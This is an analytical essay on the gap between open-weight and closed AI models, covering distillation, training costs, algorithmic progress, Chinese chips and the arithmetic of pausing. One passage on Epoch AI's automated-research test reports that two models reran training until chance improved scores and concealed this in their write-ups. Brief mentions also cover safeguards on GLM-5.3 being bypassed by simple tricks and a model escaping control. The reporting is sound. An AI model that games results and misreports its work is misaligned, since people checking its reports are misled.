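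Public tests overstate the ability of open-weight models, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall on the revised Artificial Analysis index suggested. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 tests, estimates that open models are four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public coding test run by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On CAISI's private test, in which a model rewrites programs in a different programming language, they scored 42% and 61%.

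Open-weight models often trail closed ones by longer in cybersecurity than in general ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which did very well on general tests, was significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest closed models. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall. AISI's July estimate compared open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. After such a jump, the measured gap keeps growing until an open-weight model makes a similar jump.

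These measures show no steady trend. AISI's cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's general gap had widened slightly from three months. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in one popular index and found that the gap would close on the date in the title. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average gap across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

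These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage, because they count only released models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally, and notes that Chinese labs keep improving theirs during the months American labs spend on testing before release. If Anthropic had finished a model two months before releasing it, a follower three months behind the released version would be five months behind Anthropic. Open developers also have unreleased models, but they seem to hold them for less time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service less than two weeks before it published the weights.

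The difference in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays constant. Mozilla estimated that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and that the task length closed models could manage doubled every 5.5 months. Open-weight models were therefore 5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months behind. If the doubling time fell to 2.75 months and the gap stayed at 4.4 months, closed models would handle tasks about three times as long as open-weight models could.

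### Learning from the leaders' answers

Followers may be keeping up partly by learning from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains another model to produce similar ones. Leading labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also do it with a leader's model, without seeing that model's parameters. Each good answer gives the rival a worked example that it would otherwise have to pay experts to write or find through trial and error.

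In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain how the accounts could pass for ordinary customers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation.

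The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory on distillation, naming six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and concluded that it had significantly shortened their development and cut its cost.

There is better evidence of how much the companies copied than of how much the copying helped them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures did not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. The agencies cited billions of tokens, or word-pieces, but the training run in the opening section uses 15 trillion, so the copied answers can't have replaced ordinary training data. They could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, where a few good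 examples of reasoning help more than a lot of ordinary text.

Another hint is Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests may come from distillation. Closed developers try to block requests for exploits, so a rival training on their models' outputs presumably collects few examples. Moonshot might also have had other priorities.

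If followers do depend on distillation, meaning they train on the answers of the leaders' models, a pause by the leaders would slow the followers too. Suppose the leaders stop for a year and the followers are three months behind. The followers catch up in three months, since they can still learn from the leaders' existing models. If they then kept their old speed, they would end the year nine months of progress past the point where the leaders stopped. If they slowed to half that speed because they had no better model to learn from, they would end it four and a half months past. In this example, dependence on distillation halves the followers' eventual lead, but they still overtake the leaders.

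The leaders could also make distillation harder by restricting access to their best models, but that would not restrict access to models already published. Anyone can collect answers from a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro without an account, and no one can revoke their access.

### What a few labs can still decide

If the danger lies in many people having a capability, restraint by the leading labs can only delay it, so far by months. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In June, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that it was already too late to keep such abilities from attackers. By late September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities,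 which meant the defenders had gained about five months.

The delay has stayed about the same since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched one Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Moonshot published its weights. The delay's usefulness depends on how fast defenders work. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

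Keeping a capability out of general circulation also requires every developer who has it to hold back, because one open release can spread it. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of withholding its weights. The chance that all of them do so is 0.8³, or 51%, for three developers and 0.8⁷, or 21%, for seven. Having few developers therefore helps, but only while few others can match the capability.

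If the danger lies in a capability existing at all, the leading labs have more power. A model could escape its developer's control before anyone publishes its weights. Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up", since the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible first. As long as that is true, three or four labs decide when each new capability first appears. If they paused, they would delay it for everyone, at least until a follower caught up and could decide whether to go further.

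### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models let people use AI without depending on a company that might read their data, raise its prices or withdraw the model they rely on. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease where there is no signal.

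Open weights also help safety researchers. Some of their work involves examining a model's internal activity or changing its parameters to see what happens, which they cannot do through an ordinary closed service. AISI uses open-weight models for part of its research. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission, whereas METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on terms that let the company redact its conclusions. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that hacking abilities useful to attackers also help people trying to secure their own systems.

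Open weights also limit the power of the leading labs. In September, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points on one index and cost 60% as much. If the labs used a pause to raise prices or decide who could have advanced AI, many of their customers could switch to open models. This partly answers the fear that pacing would become a cartel. It also makes a pause more expensive for the labs, because customers could leave just as easily if the labs paused for good reasons.

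Some supporters of open release think the labs' warnings are self-interested. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the heads of American labs would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious competitive threat. They may well see such a threat, but they could also be right about the danger. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October. He wrote that the risks had started to materialise, though he took the surge of effort to fix the flaws as a sign that the system was working.

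Some developers that used to publish their best models have become more selective. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, but offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept others closed, including the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max and the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus, according to Epoch AI's list of models. Others have become more open. Mozilla noted in September that a major American lab had recently returned to open weights and that Washington had considered but rejected a ban. Amazon then published Ergo in December. If Moonshot also stopped publishing its best models, people could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the gap between open and closed models would widen until another developer published a better one.

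## Do cheaper training and better algorithms bring in more developers?

A company that downloads an open-weight model still can't train a better one without chips, data and experienced staff. But training gets cheaper every year, so a company that can't afford to match today's best model may be able to in two years. The leading labs also spend more each year on their newest models, so the number of developers who can train the best current model may stay small even as more become able to match the best model of a few years ago.

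### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguished two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that an actor who keeps spending the same amount reaches a higher level. Training gets cheaper because newer chips do more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

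Suppose a large lab, a mid-sized company and a hobbyist all want a model that can find serious security flaws, and none of them can afford to train one. As training gets cheaper, the lab can afford it first, then the company, and eventually the hobbyist. By then the lab has moved on to capabilities that the other two can't reach. Pilz and colleagues concluded that the biggest spenders would usually encounter dangerous capabilities first and have some time to prepare defences before others caught up.

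The leaders lose this advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing by spending more on that task, and everyone else catches up. General-purpose models show no sign of such a ceiling yet.

### What a $100 million capability costs two years later

Suppose a frontier developer spends $100 million to train a model with a new capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a follower could train an equally capable model for $100 million ÷ 2³ = $12.5 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown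 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the frontier run two years later would cost $100 million × 2.4² = $576 million.

Both rates are 2024 estimates with wide margins of error. Ho and colleagues estimated that the halving time could be 5 to 14 months, which would put the follower's cost between $3.6 million and $30 million. The example also leaves out cheaper chips. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and if that trend continued, the $12.5 million would fall to about $6 million.

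Newer figures change both costs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for only a 2.1-fold yearly improvement in algorithms, compared with 2.83-fold in the earlier estimate. The best recent indication of spending growth is OpenAI's cloud bill, which its president expected to rise 3.1-fold, from $16 billion in 2025 to $50 billion in 2026.

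| | 2024 estimates | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 2.83-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Cost of the $100 million capability after two years | $12.5 million | $22.7 million |
| Yearly growth in frontier spending | 2.4-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Cost of the frontier run after two years | $576 million | $977 million |
| Frontier run divided by fixed capability | 46 | 43 |

The newer figures are also imperfect, because Gundlach and colleagues studied the same period as Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023, and OpenAI's bill includes the cost of serving users. But on either set of figures, repeating an old achievement costs less than a quarter of what it did two years earlier, and the newest achievement costs more than 40 times as much as repeating the old one.

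The same rates show how far behind a smaller budget leaves a developer. If the leader spends *k* times as much as a follower, algorithms improve *a*-fold a year and both budgets grow *g*-fold a year, then

years the follower needs to match the leader's present model = ln *k* / ln(*a* × *g*)

At the 2024 rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.2 years behind. If its budget never grows, it is 2.2 years behind. To be only three months behind, as Moonshot was in early December, a follower would have to spend about 60% as much as the leader. Moonshot probably spends much less than that. If so, it is keeping up partly through something the formula omits, such as distillation or unusually good methods of its own.

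### How researchers measure better algorithms

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of hundreds of language models, predicting each model's errors from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the year it came out. They credited algorithms with any improvement over time that size and text didn't explain, and found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity in much the same way. But later models were usually also bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a new technique from the effect of a larger budget.

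Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular techniques and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most techniques saved less than half the compute. All of them together made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

Two changes mattered much more at large scale. The bigger one was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a low standard of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Its extrapolated advantage was 352-fold at about 10^22 operations, which Gundlach and colleagues took as typical of notable models in 2023. The other change, a better rule for dividing compute between more parameters and more text, gave a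 further 3.7-fold gain. Together they account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers with small budgets gained less than 100-fold from all the improvements combined, while those training at the 2023 level gained about 3,400-fold. The largest runs of 2023 used far more compute, so they may have gained even more.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a simple way to picture the issue, using a straight line:

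capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

An invention that raises *b* helps every developer equally, while one that raises *k* helps developers with more compute more. If an invention raises *k* by one point per tenfold increase in compute, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute as another gains three points more from it.

Ho and colleagues had looked for effects of the second kind in the historical results and judged them negligible. Experiments separate scale from time better than historical results do, but Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way from theirs. Their largest network had 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A slightly different slope in the small experiments would give a very different figure for 2023. Better algorithms have plausibly favoured the largest developers, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

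Gains that appear mainly at large scale still produce an access effect. If a new method makes a very large run 100 times as efficient, a follower can match the old result for a hundredth of the cost. That helps a follower with tens of millions of dollars, such as a well-funded start-up, but does much less for a university group that could only afford small runs.

Past rates of efficiency improvement may also overstate what newcomers will gain. A company that starts today already uses transformers, so it can't gain from switching to them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency of one family of modern models appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Further savings depend on inventions that nobody has made yet, or that leading labs have made and kept secret.

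### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known test of the access effect came from DeepSeek, a company backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In a December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. V3 matched leading closed models on many tests. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained from V3 to reason through problems at length. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

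The $5.6 million covered only chip rental for V3's training. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the further training that produced R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. The servers would last for years and do other work, so that figure overstates the cost of V3, but it is a better guide to what a newcomer would have needed to match DeepSeek's work.

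The low cost was also less surprising than the market's reaction suggested. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost up to $100 million. Over the 21 months before V3 came out, the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress implies a 6.2-fold saving, and cheaper chips add a 1.8-fold saving, so matching GPT-4 should have cost about $9 million. V3 cost less than that and was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek's engineers did somewhat better than the trend implied.

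The episode brought in one developer, DeepSeek, which was well equipped and had been preparing for years. DeepSeek published its methods, so smaller developers could use them, but so could the leading labs, which had far more chips. Training one impressive model cheaply was not enough to keep DeepSeek at the frontier, and by October 2026 its best released model was well behind.

### Does AI-assisted research widen the lead?

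Frontier developers also pay for the research that comes before a training run, and AI now does a growing share of it. In a 2023 footnote, Pilz and colleagues suggested that a lab with the best models and the most compute could run more and better automated researchers, whose discoveries would extend its lead.

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigation took 11 weeks and included interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the tests, and was 1.4-fold when METR included other labs' models. The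 1.4-fold figure might mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, or that the estimate for Anthropic alone is too high.

A lasting difference in speed would soon lengthen the lead. Suppose a follower is three months behind and keeps its old pace while the leader doubles its own. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress, and the follower needs another 15 months to reach that point. If the leader is only 1.4 times as fast, the follower needs about eight months. But followers use AI in their research too. If each gets the same speedup from AI three months after the leader does, the lead stays at three months, though each month represents more progress than before.

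We can't yet tell from public models which of these is happening. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included. Rivals can't buy access to those internal models or train on their answers.

Secrecy about methods may matter as much as secrecy about models. Anthropic justified the redactions in METR's assessment by saying that the evidence could speed up other developers. This suggests that it thinks its rivals lack something besides chips, though any company has commercial reasons to guard its research. The example of the $100 million capability depends on followers learning about better algorithms. If the best new algorithms stay inside one lab, that lab gets the performance effect, and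 nobody else gets the access effect until they rediscover the methods, hire people who know them, or learn them some other way.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a lab whose researchers become more productive has a reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

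research progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes the work of both people and AI. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress 1.46-fold, and doubling research compute as well makes it twofold. Counting the extra compute this way cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

If Tadepalli is right, AI-assisted research favours labs with a lot of compute even when everyone can use the same AI. If two labs had equally productive researchers but one had ten times the research compute, that lab would progress 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. The exponents are rough, but under any formula in which experiments are necessary, the lab that can run more of them has some advantage.

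Access to AI labour is also unequal. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each use more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day at customer prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. That is more than $1.75 million per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own models, while a start-up would have to pay full price or use a cheaper and usually weaker open-weight model.

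AI might instead help small companies compete if it could make discoveries cheaply on its own, because they could use it in place of the researchers they lack. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way of improving a trained model. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method devised by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. At $3 an hour, the chip time would have cost $9,000 per model, which almost any company could afford.

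Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and with equal training time it got 15%. It had also apparently adapted existing methods rather than inventing one. Claude Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups concealed this or played it down. A company relying on them would therefore have needed skilled researchers to check their work.

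Newer models that probably knew of the human method from their training data still did not match its results. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Even a published discovery may therefore not help a new developer without people who can make it work. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye emphasise that models are improving exceptionally fast. If the next models can do such research for a few thousand dollars, a lack of expertise will be less of a barrier, but the cost of large experiments will still be one.

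### Which agreements can stay small?

Each year, more developers could violate an agreement that bans a fixed capability. About 1,000 of the chips in the opening section's example could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in *Taking control*, in a month. Five years later, five or six chips could train an equally capable model in a month if algorithms improve as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, or about 24 chips at the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues found. Regulators could lower the limit each year, as the proposal intends, but they would soon be looking for training runs on hardware that fits in a single office.

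The 1974 moratorium also covered fixed classes of experiment, but it ended before the method had spread enough to matter much. A longer moratorium would have had to restrain many more laboratories.

Some capabilities take little compute even when they are first developed. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. They think similar biological models could help someone design a weapon. An agreement among frontier developers would not cover the many laboratories able to train such a model.

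An agreement about the newest capabilities can stay limited to a few developers as long as the frontier keeps moving. For example, if the leading labs agree to let outsiders test each new model before release, they don't need the consent of developers two years behind, because those developers won't have the newest capabilities. A developer that catches up has to join, but rising costs limit how often that happens.

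A pause is different because it fixes the capability that followers have to match. Suppose the leaders stop after a $1 billion training run. At the 2024 rate of algorithmic progress, a follower could match it for $125 million after two years and for $16 million after four. If the leaders only slow down, followers still catch up, but later. A follower that is 14 months behind catches up after 14 months if the leaders stop, after 28 months if they continue at half speed, and after 56 months if they continue at three quarters of their speed. So the more the leaders slow down, the sooner followers have to join them for the restraint to last.

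These estimates assume that algorithms keep improving while the leaders hold back, but progress might slow. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the most valuable methods only show their benefits in large training runs. If so, limiting those runs would make such methods harder to discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms stop raising capability once they get too far ahead of the available training compute. An enforced limit on compute would then slow followers as well as leaders. A voluntary pause by the leading labs would slow followers less, because they could keep buying chips and running larger experiments.

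## How far does competition from China limit restraint?

If the leading American labs paused, Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba would be among the developers best placed to overtake them. An American law could bind Amazon and Meta along with Anthropic, but not a company in Beijing. How long American labs can hold back therefore depends on how far behind the Chinese labs are and on whether the two governments can agree on limits.

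### Chinese developers and their chips

In late 2026 Moonshot had the strongest Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi were further behind, and ByteDance also trains large models. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee in April that American export controls and a shortage of capital limited Chinese labs' access to compute, especially at start-ups. The big Chinese companies also spend less than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, or about $18 billion a year. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on cloud computing in 2026 alone.

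Pilz and colleagues estimate that the United States has five times as much computing power in large AI clusters as China. If the best Chinese lab had a fifth of the leader's budget, the previous section's formula would put it about ten months behind. Most measurements put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind, so Chinese labs are doing better than their share of the chips would suggest. In a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic said that democracies had a substantial lead in compute. The Decoder reports that Anthropic explained the narrow gap between the labs partly by chip smuggling and Chinese labs' use of American computing power through foreign data centres. Anthropic competes with these labs, and their engineers probably deserve some of the credit.

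China's own chips are much further behind than its models. Huawei designs the best-known ones, but its manufacturer cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and must use an older, slower method. An analysis that Anthropic cited estimated that Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's share could fall even if it made as many chips as before, or more, because Nvidia's total could grow faster. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind". A lab can partly make up for worse chips by using more of them, which is one reason China can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models.

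The H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies may buy from Nvidia, and they need an American licence for it. It does about as many operations a second as an H100, so 30,000 of them could carry out the three-month training run described in the opening section. But Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

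A Chinese lab can also rent better chips abroad, train a model there and copy the parameters home. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to prevent this. Data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need licences to import the most advanced chips, because the department thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) linked the rule to reports that the department had ignored smuggling.

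The rule also loosens some controls. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule repeals a worldwide licensing scheme from the Biden administration, which officials had already stopped enforcing, and exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba is a retailer and ByteDance runs social media, so the rule's effect on both companies depends heavily on how narrowly officials read that exemption. The rule will also take time to affect Chinese models, since labs can keep using the chips they already have.

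### How long would a lead last?

Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, allowed. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he argued that if they slowed more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would "pull ahead".

His claim can be turned into a sum. Let one unit of progress be what the followers achieve in a month at their usual speed. The leaders start *m* units ahead and then move at a fraction *s* of the followers' speed. After *t* months, the followers have gained *t* units and the leaders *st*, so the remaining lead is *m* − (1 − *s*)*t*. It reaches zero after

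*t* = *m* / (1 − *s*) months

| Estimate of the lead | Full halt | Half speed | Three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months (CAISI, GLM-5.2) | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 8 months (CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

The 1974 moratorium lasted seven months. American labs could halt for that long without being overtaken by Chinese labs if they had a lead of eight months, but not with a lead of three or six. With a three-month lead, they could slow to about 57% of the Chinese labs' speed for seven months without being overtaken.

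Slowing down gently makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay. The followers will reach each new capability *m* months after the leaders would have reached it without slowing down, so the leaders alone can delay its arrival by at most *m* months. Amodei hoped that pacing might give researchers an extra year or two before models became critically powerful. A lead of three to eight months cannot provide that unless China slows down too.

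The lead may be longer than these estimates if the leaders have recently sped up, because the followers will then need more time to cover the same ground. For example, if American labs have a three-month lead and spent those three months advancing twice as fast as Chinese labs, Chinese labs would need six months to make the same progress. American labs could then halve their speed without losing any of their lead, because they would still be advancing as fast as the Chinese labs. The leaders' unreleased models lengthen the lead further.

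The lead could also disappear much faster than the formula predicts. A spy who copied the parameters of an American lab's best model would erase most of the lead in a day. And Chinese labs may have better models than they have released. Nobody can measure the lead to within a month, so a cautious government would stop well before the calculated date.

The formula also assumes that the followers keep their usual speed. If they move at *f* times that speed instead, the lead lasts *m* / (*f* − *s*) months. This changes the result for a three-month lead a great deal:

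| What the followers do | Leaders halt | Leaders go at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their usual speed | 3 months | 6 months |
| Speed up by a quarter, for instance because they win the leaders' customers | 2.4 months | 4 months |
| Slow down by a quarter because they lack chips | 4 months | 12 months |
| Get half of their progress from the leaders' new work | 6 months | 12 months |
| Agree to go at half speed | 6 months | The lead never closes |

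In the fourth row, half of the followers' progress depends on what the leaders are currently discovering, so when the leaders slow to a fraction *s* of their usual speed, the followers slow to (1 + *s*)/2 of theirs. This assumption fits followers who learn from new papers, departing staff or each new model. It fits distillation less well, since followers who rely on distillation would probably slow down only after they had caught up.

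Export controls help leaders sustain a slowdown more than a halt. If the controls cut the followers' speed by a quarter, leaders can halt completely for one more month or work at half speed for twice as long.

### Is it safe to slow down first?

David Sacks and other opponents of a slowdown argue that rivals with fewer qualms would use it to catch up. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that Congress could not impose a moratorium without losing the country's edge over China. Bessent said in November that the labs' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. They have a point if powerful AI is dangerous wherever it appears, because a unilateral pause would give the followers a chance to build it first. The followers' safeguards may also be weaker. Anthropic's researchers found that simple tricks got past those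 on GLM-5.3.

However, this argument only counts against slowing down by more than the lead. A lab that is six months ahead could spend two of them on safety and still be first. Opponents of slowing down would also have to argue that shrinking the lead is dangerous, perhaps because the lead is hard to measure or because American companies need a wide margin to deter an attack.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that anyone has shown why a lead matters so much. He asks which capabilities the lead covers and how a slightly better model turns into military domination, when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. A one-month Chinese lead in an ordinary technology would matter little. A lead in AI matters much more if AI soon automates its own development, a process Amodei believes has started,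 because a small advantage could then grow quickly.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the US lead over China is far too short to solve the problem. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

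His plan uses up some of the lead to make an agreement more likely. That could be worthwhile, but a short lead leaves little time to negotiate. Governments rarely negotiate a treaty in three months, and if the talks failed, the United States would resume with little or no lead. American negotiators would also have less to offer as the deadline approached, since China could get closer to the frontier just by waiting.

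Smaller measures fit within the lead more easily. In November, Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. It also estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Even a three-month lead would cover the delay to AI research automation and the delay of a few days, but the delay to white-collar automation might need a longer lead. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

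### Could both sides slow down?

Amodei responds to the short lead by asking China to slow down as well. ABC News describes several levels of agreement he considered, each harder to reach than the one before. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. They could also limit how fast AI improves itself. He thought each side would lose "relatively little strategic advantage" by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country its deterrent.

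The arithmetic supports him if both sides comply. If both go at half speed, neither gains on the other, and the followers need six months instead of three to reach the leaders' present position. But this is a better deal for the United States than for China, which would have to agree to stay behind. China might prefer a ceiling on capability, which would let its labs catch up before both sides stopped, but the United States would probably object. Missile treaties were easier in this respect because a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more missiles. Nobody knows of a similar point at which better AI stops being useful.

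Amodei also wanted the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and the use of foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Two days later the paper quoted experts who saw no real conflict between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not, and who thought both camps wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

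Amodei's two requests are in tension. Export controls lengthen the lead, which gives American labs more time to slow down, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to see pacing as a trick. Both can be pursued at once, since the United States negotiated missile limits with the Soviet Union while restricting Soviet access to advanced computers. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, though they would lose some of the lead that the controls protect.

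There is reasonable evidence that Chinese leaders also want some limits on AI. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver could not accelerate with confidence unless the brakes worked. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published the second version of a national AI safety framework, which discusses the danger of losing control of AI. The government already makes companies submit public chatbots for review before release, mainly to check for forbidden political content, so it is unlikely to welcome an AI that nobody can control.

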